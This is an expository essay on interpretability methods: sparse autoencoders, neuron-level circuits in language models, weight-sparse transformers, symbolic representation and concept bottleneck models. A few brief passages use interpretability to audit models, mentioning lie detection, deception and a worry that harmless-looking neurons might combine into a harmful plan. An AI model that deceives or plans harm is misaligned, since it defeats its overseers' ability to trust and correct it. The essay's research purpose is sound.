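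Replacing a large model's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can seriously reduce the model's accuracy. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers did this to some of GPT-4's activations, using an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

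### Where learned features go wrong

The sparsity penalty can produce misleading features. In the three-symptom network, suppose λ is 0.1 and a patient has fever and cough. The best solution with separate features sets each to 0.9, for an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. If the SAE has a spare feature that points halfway between fever and cough, it can use that feature alone at 0.95. The error is then 0.0025 and the penalty 0.095, so the total falls from 0.19 to about 0.10. The objective therefore favours a "fever and cough" feature, although the network stores the two symptoms separately.

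The "fever" feature would then stay inactive for patients who also have a cough. Researchers call this absorption. A recall test would show that the feature misses these patients, but its strongest examples would all fit the label "fever". A feature can also split as an SAE gets larger, for example from "fever" into "fever in children" and "fever in adults". Both labels may be accurate, but the number of features then depends on the size of the SAE as much as on the number of concepts in the network.

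Some information doesn't fit along a straight direction. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart. An SAE could cover the circle with seven features, one for each day. Their labels would be correct but would omit the order of the days, which the network must use to work out which day comes three days after Friday. A label for the whole circle, such as "day of the week, in a cycle", would be more useful.

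Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise further objections to SAEs in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct remains as an error term that nobody can interpret, and using learned features to follow a model throughout its training takes extra computation. They also suspect that SAEs make unjustified assumptions about the geometry and frequency of features. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs consistently fail to remove polysemanticity even when they reconstruct activations well.

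Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how hopes for the method faded in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and features were less specific than their labels. A "God" feature, for instance, might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Learned features also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

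These problems weaken the main reason for preferring learned features to neurons, though they don't make the features useless. An SAE's reconstruction error is worth accepting only if its features are much easier to interpret than the units they replace.

### Circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features measured the wrong numbers. Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The block computes thousands of hidden activations from a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A table of weights, the down projection, then mixes these activations into a shorter list, which the block adds to the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits used the mixed outputs as its baseline, whereas Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations before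 the mixing.

Suppose one hidden unit responds to fever and another to cough, and an output is 0.6 times the first activation minus 0.8 times the second. The hidden units can be labeled "fever" and "cough", but no single label fits the output. Arora and colleagues think the hidden activations work better because they, unlike the outputs, have a privileged basis.

They tested this with circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The sentences followed four templates. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They ranked the components by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all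 the others to their average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

(preference with only the circuit − preference with everything averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything averaged).

If these three preferences are 3.8, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages out the circuit and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It should be close to 0, because little of the preference should remain without the circuit.

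In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A better way of estimating each component's effect closed that gap.

The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps between its values on two contrasting sentences and averages the slope of the output over those steps. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces the model's curved functions with straight-line approximations and needs only one backward pass through the network. Both methods multiply the change in activation by a slope to estimate its effect on the output. In the temperature network, the activation rises from −0.62 to 0.55 between the two patients and the slope is the output weight, 0.5, so the estimated effect is about 0.58, which matches the rise in output from 0.19 to 0.77.

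With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the researchers had no contrasting sentences, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. An SAE circuit could include the error term if the term's effect was large enough, so the comparison was not biased against SAEs in this important respect.

The result shows that a few neurons control a specific behaviour, but not that each has one meaning, since two hundred polysemantic neurons could determine whether a verb is singular or plural. Agreement in template sentences is also a narrow test, because the circuit only has to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb.

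In a second task, Arora and colleagues gave a version of the same model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels. Those 23 neurons fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study had found the same categories in a different model by using learned features.

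Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label for five of the six groups, but left it unchanged for the "state" group. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing one neuron had the predicted effect, so this result is stronger evidence that at least some neurons are worth labeling individually.

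But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their labels made sense, and the other 234 may be harder to interpret. They also left 12 neurons out of their circuits by hand. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They suggest grouping neurons and improving the automatic labels.

### How many neurons have one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each half a pole. The distinction matters because many recent models compute an activation by multiplying two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

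From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly

- 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- 7% have two related jobs
- 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns as the network trains. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Superposition predicts mixtures of concepts that have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization predicts concepts with a traceable connection.

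Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. These examples give some support to "V shape" because "cats and cars" would not cover them. Such support is needed because it's easy to invent a broad label for almost any pair of concepts after seeing them. But an October 30 revision of the essay clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Testing how much of the activation the shape explains would require pictures of V shapes that resemble neither cats nor cars, and of cats without V-shaped faces.

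In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find it, now argues that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car feature there for later use. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

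An earlier design change had a similar but smaller effect. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an activation function that let people quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, up from 35%. The function may also have made some other features harder to find, so a higher share of readable neurons doesn't necessarily mean that more of the network's computation is readable.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise. Including weak activations brings in more related topics. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its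 examples still look polysemantic.

For the same reason, progress since 2023 is hard to measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% in the earlier project with Bills and colleagues. With a sample of 500, the sampling error is about four points either way. But the earlier project used a different standard, judging labels by their correlation scores. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi likewise objects that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't comparable.

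### Predicting and removing activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. The paper groups each neuron's activations into modes, according to which earlier components drive the neuron and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had only one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but the paper describes some as genuinely polysemantic.

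Their labels predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which rarely includes near misses. In a more informative test, they removed a neuron's activation, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations predicted from the label. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The labels therefore captured much of what the rest of the model uses, at least when the neuron fires strongly.

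Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. This raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%. Keeping fewer neurons therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as keeping fewer SAE features, but it doesn't require training a second network.

A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

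These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because a circuit for verb agreement has to preserve one choice, while inneratom-ai required the model to predict every token almost as well as before. A person can study the neurons behind a specific answer but can't follow 286,000 activations for each token.

The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token. With it included, inneratom-ai reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this effect in the model Tigges and colleagues used, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

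### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic label based on the inputs doesn't mention the name.

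In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that neurons usually carry arbitrary mixtures of concepts. However, it covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion, and the same neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable, which fits the groups in the Dallas circuit better than a search for one neuron per fact.

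The 2026 studies all find more structure in neurons than researchers expected from the superposition account, but they measure different things. Arora and colleagues count the neurons behind a behaviour, Cammarata counts the jobs of each pole, and Shone and Dunlap count the concepts added at once. None of these counts rules out superposition. The three-symptom network uses superposition, yet three of its four signed halves each have a single name.

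The figures are also weak evidence of completeness. Even if 90% of poles have one main job, some concepts may have no neuron of their own, and the weak activations that labels ignore may matter in combination. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could form part of a harmful plan when it fires together with another. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is unknown how well the results carry over to the leading companies' closed models.

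### Choosing what to label

For an MLP block, it makes sense to start with the hidden activations before the down projection, because using them requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error. If activations can have either sign, the researcher should examine positive and negative activations separately, because they have opposite effects on the residual stream and may occur on different inputs. A single label is justified only if it describes both, as "temperature relative to normal" does for a unit that is positive for fevers and negative for chills.

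The label should describe what the neuron adds as well as what activates it. If the two differ, the label should include both, as in "responds to passwords and Gospels, adds 'John'". If either part has several meanings, a list is more accurate than a vague word that covers them all. The researcher can label each meaning separately if something observable distinguishes them, such as the earlier neurons that drive it. Otherwise, someone who sees only the activation can't know which label applies.

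It is better to label a group of neurons than a single neuron when changing one has little effect but changing several together has the predicted effect. The researcher should choose the neurons using one set of inputs and test the group on another, since it's easy to assemble a convincing group by leaving out neurons that don't fit. A group also suits information with a shape, such as the cycle of weekdays, if the label describes the arrangement.

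Learned features are more useful where there are no natural units to label. The residual stream is the clearest case, because each of its numbers mixes the contributions of many neurons. Learned features may also help with a concept that doesn't match any neuron or small group of neurons. A researcher who uses them should report how many are active at a time and how much worse the model predicts when the output of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the original activations. Retraining the SAE from a different random start, and again at a different size, would show whether the feature is stable or splits into several.

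A unit may not need a label if the aim is only to detect something. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than searches by keyword or similarity. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. Someone with plenty of labeled examples should probably train a classifier to detect harmful text, and use neurons to investigate why the model produces it.

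## Deciding whether one model family can serve both uses

A hospital that wants both accurate diagnoses and explanations its doctors can follow could train one family of networks at several complexities, as Jin, Sendhoff and Körner proposed in 2005. A large network would make the predictions and a small one would provide insight. The hospital could instead train one accurate network and fit a separate, readable model to its outputs. It could also build a single network with a readable layer, so that every prediction passes through units with known meanings.

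These arrangements differ mainly in how closely the readable part is tied to the model that makes the predictions. Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

| Arrangement | Gained | Lost | Does the readable part describe the model in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
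| One family at several complexities | One training procedure, and rules learned from the true answers | Any guaranteed link between the small and large networks | Only if the small network also makes the predictions |
| Accurate network with a stand-in | Free choice of the accurate network | Certainty about cases outside the test | Its outputs, as far as fidelity goes, but not necessarily its steps |
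| Network with a readable layer | Units that the prediction depends on | Some accuracy or computing time, and often the cost of labeling data | The steps after the layer, if the labels are complete |

### Two networks from one front

The four-connection and five-connection breast cancer networks come from the same front, but they can disagree if the hospital uses the larger one for diagnosis and the rule from the smaller one as its explanation. A sample with a cell size score of 2 and a bare nuclei score of 10 gives 14(0.2) + 8.55(1.0) = 11.35 in the larger network, far above the cut-off of 6.45, so the diagnosis is "malignant". The smaller network uses only cell size and classifies the same sample as benign, so its rule can't explain the diagnosis.

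The larger network correctly classifies 28 more of the 699 cases than the smaller one, so the two disagree on at least 28. They can also agree for different reasons. Both classify a sample with scores of 3 and 10 as malignant, but in the larger network two thirds of the total (8.55 of 12.75) comes from bare nuclei.

The small network is still useful for learning about the disease. It learned from the true diagnoses, so it doesn't inherit the larger network's mistakes.

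### What a stand-in can miss

A stand-in learns from the accurate network's outputs, so it usually has higher fidelity than a small network trained separately. But as Rudin objected, it may use different inputs than the accurate network does. For example, it might use pulse where the network uses temperature and still match nearly every output, because pulse and temperature rise together in the hospital's records.

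*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) proposes comparing gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. Changing pulse alone affects the stand-in's output but not the network's, so comparing their gradients exposes the difference. Wetzel's method searches for a short formula whose gradient points in the same direction as the network's at every data point. In the five-connection network, the slopes for cell size and bare nuclei are always in the ratio 14 to 8.55. A successful search would therefore return 14x₂ + 8.55x₆, or another formula that carries the same information. This identifies the quantity the network bases its decision on, but not how the network computes it.

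An experiment with a known answer shows how much matching a network's outputs can differ from matching its steps. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which exactly eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active at a time. They then trained a transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input by combining a few learned features. The transcoder had as many features as the block had neurons, and the same number active at a time.

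The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between what each true neuron adds to the output and what the most similar learned feature adds was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a block's output almost exactly while its features only loosely resemble the block's neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which sees only the block's output, reached a similarity of 0.47.

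### A family of sparse language models

The 2005 experiments used networks with a few dozen connections at most. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a similar idea on language models that write Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models of different sizes and limited the number of nonzero weights, a measure of complexity close to the one Jin and Sendhoff used.

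Training starts with a dense model, in which almost all weights are nonzero. After every step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, up to a set limit, and changes the rest to zero. For example, if a table contains 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and the limit is two, it becomes 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The updates still cover every weight, so the third weight can return if it later grows larger than one of the two that were kept, again ignoring signs. The limit falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

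Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find each circuit, they trained an on-off switch for every node, meaning each neuron and each other point where components read or write numbers. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. The search minimises the task error plus a penalty for each node left on, which is again the weighted score E + λΩ.

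Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. For most comparisons, a circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, about as small as the networks from which Jin and Sendhoff read rules. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, then finds the opening mark and carries its type to the end of the string.

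A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates nesting. Because the average falls as more text is added, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the study's best evidence that we can learn something about a family of models by studying a readable member, although it is only one case.

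They chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The circuit for nested lists was harder to isolate than the first one. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so someone who didn't already know the task would struggle to trace it.

### The price of readable circuits

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models worse at predicting code and their circuits smaller. This is the trade-off the 2005 thesis would lead us to expect. But making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its predictions better and its circuits smaller, so the number of connections can't explain that improvement.

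Description length rises in this case. Recording the positions of the nonzero weights takes about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in ten is nonzero, and about 8.1 bits if one in 100 is. By that measure, the more readable model is more complex. Having few connections per neuron seems to help readers, and a larger network can spread the same connections over more neurons.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is because modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered nonzero weights leave most of each block empty. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025)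 reports that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

The family therefore ranges from readable models to capable ones, but the readable ones are far too weak and compute-intensive for most practical uses. A company that wants good predictions would still use a dense model and need a way to link it to a sparse one.

### Circuits that work differently from the model

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third.

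Drori then gave the search a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the circuit had to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence opening such as "when Rita went home". In the nonsense version, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of around 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary task needed about ten nodes. There is no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

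Another test used sentences of the form "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her". Drori ran the search for circuits 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or the opposite of the one that matches the second. Only the first strategy works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong on them.

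Some nodes also changed their meaning. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the circuit, so a label based on the circuit would have been wrong.

These results weaken the claim that a small circuit reveals what a sparse model does, but they don't show that sparse training fails. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. Drori thinks that using averages might give more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also found that removing their circuits from the full models severely damaged performance. That is evidence that the nodes matter, but they could still play different roles in the full model than in the isolated circuit.

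Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They remove one weight at a time and ask a language model to write a short Python function that describes the text on which the removal matters. They then restore the weight only where the description applies, and separately only where it doesn't.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only in the described places reduces the increase to 0.002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only in the remaining text reduces the increase to 0.009, that text accounts for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so this weight scores 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A description that covers more than half of the text fails regardless of its score.

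In a sparse model by Gao and colleagues, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a short description of when they matter that held reliably on new text. The figure was 10% for a sparse model by Drori, and 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description, and describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

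### Joining a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each block. Training rewards accurate translation and also requires the models to work as hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

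This turns the sparse model into a stand-in that must match the dense model at many intermediate points. In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's "quote type" node to the value for a single mark and passed the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker.

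Bridges could fix the main weakness of the 2005 arrangement, which is that nothing connects the small network to the large one. The evidence so far covers two tasks and a four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would cost too much.

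Arora and colleagues' circuits of neurons in ordinary language models take fewer resources because they need no second model. Drori suspected that circuits found by estimating each component's effect are more faithful than circuits found by optimising the output, but had not tested this.

### Coarse and symbolic

Even if the small network did describe the large one, it would still be debatable whether a coarse network is symbolic. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that having labels isn't enough. In the systems they call Classical, a complex symbol contains simpler ones as parts, and the system operates on symbols according to their structure.

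A Classical program can turn "fever and cough" into "fever" with a rule that takes the first part of any "A and B". The same rule turns "rash and travel" into "rash". A network might instead have one node labeled "fever and cough" connected to another labeled "fever". Although the first node's label contains the word "fever", the node itself has no such part. With 20 symptoms there are 190 pairs, and the network needs separate connections for each. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that swapping the labels would not change how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols in a Classical program changes what it does.

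They argued that human thoughts must be built from parts that can be recombined, because the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, someone who can think that Rita helped Leo can also think that Leo helped Rita.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gives a stricter definition of a symbol system, with eight conditions. These include that explicit rules manipulate the symbols based only on their shape, that the rules themselves consist of symbols, and that the whole system has a systematic interpretation. A thermostat that turns on the furnace below 70 °F acts in accordance with a rule but contains no representation of it. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't require explicit rules, so a system could meet their definition and fail Harnad's.

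The four-connection temperature network fails both. It has no parts that can combine into larger expressions, and it contains no rule about fever. A person creates the rule by choosing a threshold for the output. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the cut-off for fever from 38 °C to 38.5 °C, so two doctors could get different rules from the same network.

Harnad is mainly concerned with how symbols get their meaning. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would only go from one meaningless string to another. Harnad proposes that basic symbols get their meaning from detectors that pick out categories through the senses, and suggests neural networks as a way to learn these detectors. New symbols can then get their meaning from combinations of old ones. A person who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight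 from the description "horse with stripes".

On this view, the temperature network with a threshold could be the detector behind the word "fever". It would still need a system of rules to combine "fever" with other words. Even its connection to the world is indirect, because a nurse takes the temperature and types it in. The same is true of the breast cancer networks, whose inputs are a doctor's scores.

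### Adding structure to the signals

One reply is that *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Simultaneous Generation of Signal-Type and Symbol-Type Representations* (2005) never required the network itself to be a symbol system and accepted that some processing after training would be necessary. Once the doctors agree on a threshold, they can combine "fever" with other terms. Harnad also notes that grounding is a problem for theories of the mind, not for AI in general. If the purpose is to help a doctor, the symbols only need to mean something to the doctor.

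This reply only supports the modest version of the thesis, in which small networks are easier to convert into symbols.

A second reply is that networks can have combinable structure. Smolensky (1987) described one method in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, and *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* later developed it. The method represents a structure as fillers, such as "fever", in roles, such as "first symptom". Each filler and each role is a list of numbers. The method multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role to make a table, then adds the tables for all the pairs to represent the whole structure.

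Suppose that fever is (1, 0) and cough is (0, 1), while "first symptom" is (0.6, 0.8) and "second symptom" is (0.8, −0.6). A patient who had a fever and then a cough is represented by

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Row 2** | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Multiplying each row by (0.6, 0.8) and adding up the products gives the first symptom. Row 1 gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and row 2 gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is fever. Doing the same with (0.8, −0.6) gives (0, 1), which is cough. If the cough came first, the two rows would swap places. Simply adding the two symptoms would give (1, 1) in either order, so the order would be lost.

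All four numbers in the table are graded, and none of them stands for a symptom. The representation would usually be described as a signal, yet a fixed calculation recovers its parts. The tensor product method also needs only 50,000 fillers and ten roles to represent 50,000 words in ten grammatical positions, while a network with a separate concept for each word in each position would need 500,000 concepts. For this reason, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) considers using separate concepts hopeless for natural language.

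Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated this kind of reply with a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises. If a network only associates unstructured items, it can't explain much of thought. If it does process structured items, it merely implements a symbol system and adds nothing at the level of thought. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had made many attempts to build structured representations in networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

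A doctor who wants a readable model doesn't have to settle whether the network is "merely" an implementation. That question also matters less for the 2005 thesis than the extra units the structure needs. In this example, storing which symptoms a patient has takes two numbers, while the more symbolic representation, which also stores their order, takes four.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in large models

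Recent work suggests that language models can develop symbol-like processing without anyone designing it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B, a model with about 70 billion weights, learns a rule from examples. A typical rule has the form ABA. After "dog, cup, dog" and "sun, pen, sun", the sequence "red, key" should continue with "red".

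They found that attention heads in the early layers turn tokens into abstract variables, so that "dog", "sun" and "red" all become "A". Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, predicting that "A" comes next. Heads in the later layers then look up the word that "A" stands for in the current sequence.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reproduced the first of these steps in a model trained for the purpose. The researchers copied activations between sequences that followed different rules and found three heads in the first layer that had the effect expected of abstract variables. They also compared the heads' activations across different tokens to test whether they represented a token's place in the pattern or its identity. The results matched those from the large models. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural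 Networks* (2026) conjectures more broadly that networks implicitly use tensor products when they perform symbolic tasks.

These variables are more symbolic than the output of the temperature network, because the same variable can stand for different words while taking part in the same operation. They don't clearly meet Harnad's definition, which also requires explicit rules made of symbols. Still, they count against the idea that symbols are found only in simple networks, because Llama3-70B has billions of times as many weights as the breast cancer networks.

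They are also hard to read. The researchers had to intervene on activations to find them, and the rest of the model is just as large as before. A network can therefore be simple without being symbolic, and it can be hard to understand even when it is symbolic.

### A layer of labeled units

If the user needs symbols inside an accurate network, it may be better to require them during training than to hope that they appear at low complexity. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

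concepts = g(input) and answer = f(concepts).

For breast cancer, g could be a large network that turns a microscope image into scores for cell size, bare nuclei and the other features. The second part, f, could be a weighted sum of those scores. In Wolberg's data, a doctor assigned the scores. A bottleneck model would automate the scoring, and doctors could check the results. If a doctor disagreed with the model's score of 8 for cell size, they could enter 3 and see how the diagnosis changed.

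Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design in 2020. One task was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The error was about 24% when they trained the two parts separately, about 20% when they trained them together, and about 17% for an ordinary network. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary one. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on whether the concepts contain the information the task requires. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues reported that language models with a concept bottleneck were competitive with ordinary models at classifying text.

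Training the parts together can also let extra information through the labeled units, a problem known as leakage. Suppose that a unit labeled "abnormal cell size" should be above 0.5 when the cells are abnormal. The images also show whether the cells are clumped together, which helps predict cancer but has no unit of its own. The network might learn these values:

| Cells | Value of the "abnormal cell size" unit |
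|---|---|
| Abnormal size, clumped | 0.9 |
| Abnormal size, not clumped | 0.6 |
| Normal size | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the label "abnormal cell size" is right every time. But if the second part of the network only predicts cancer when the unit is above 0.75, the diagnosis depends on clumping as well as size. A doctor would see that label as the explanation even when clumping had determined the diagnosis. If the doctor confirmed the abnormal size by setting the unit to 1, the model would predict cancer even for cells that weren't clumped.

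In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained two units to recognise the digits 4 and 5, then used the units' graded outputs to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The predictions were more accurate than the two labels alone would allow. Leakage could also explain some of the four-point gain from joint training on the bird photographs.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on removes most of this hidden information. It also removes legitimate information about uncertainty, since 0.6 can mean that the network isn't sure. Training the second part on the true concepts, as in the separately trained models, prevents it from learning to use hidden information but loses some accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot with either method, it makes sense to look for a missing concept, such as clumping, and give it its own unit, though someone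 then has to label many images for it.

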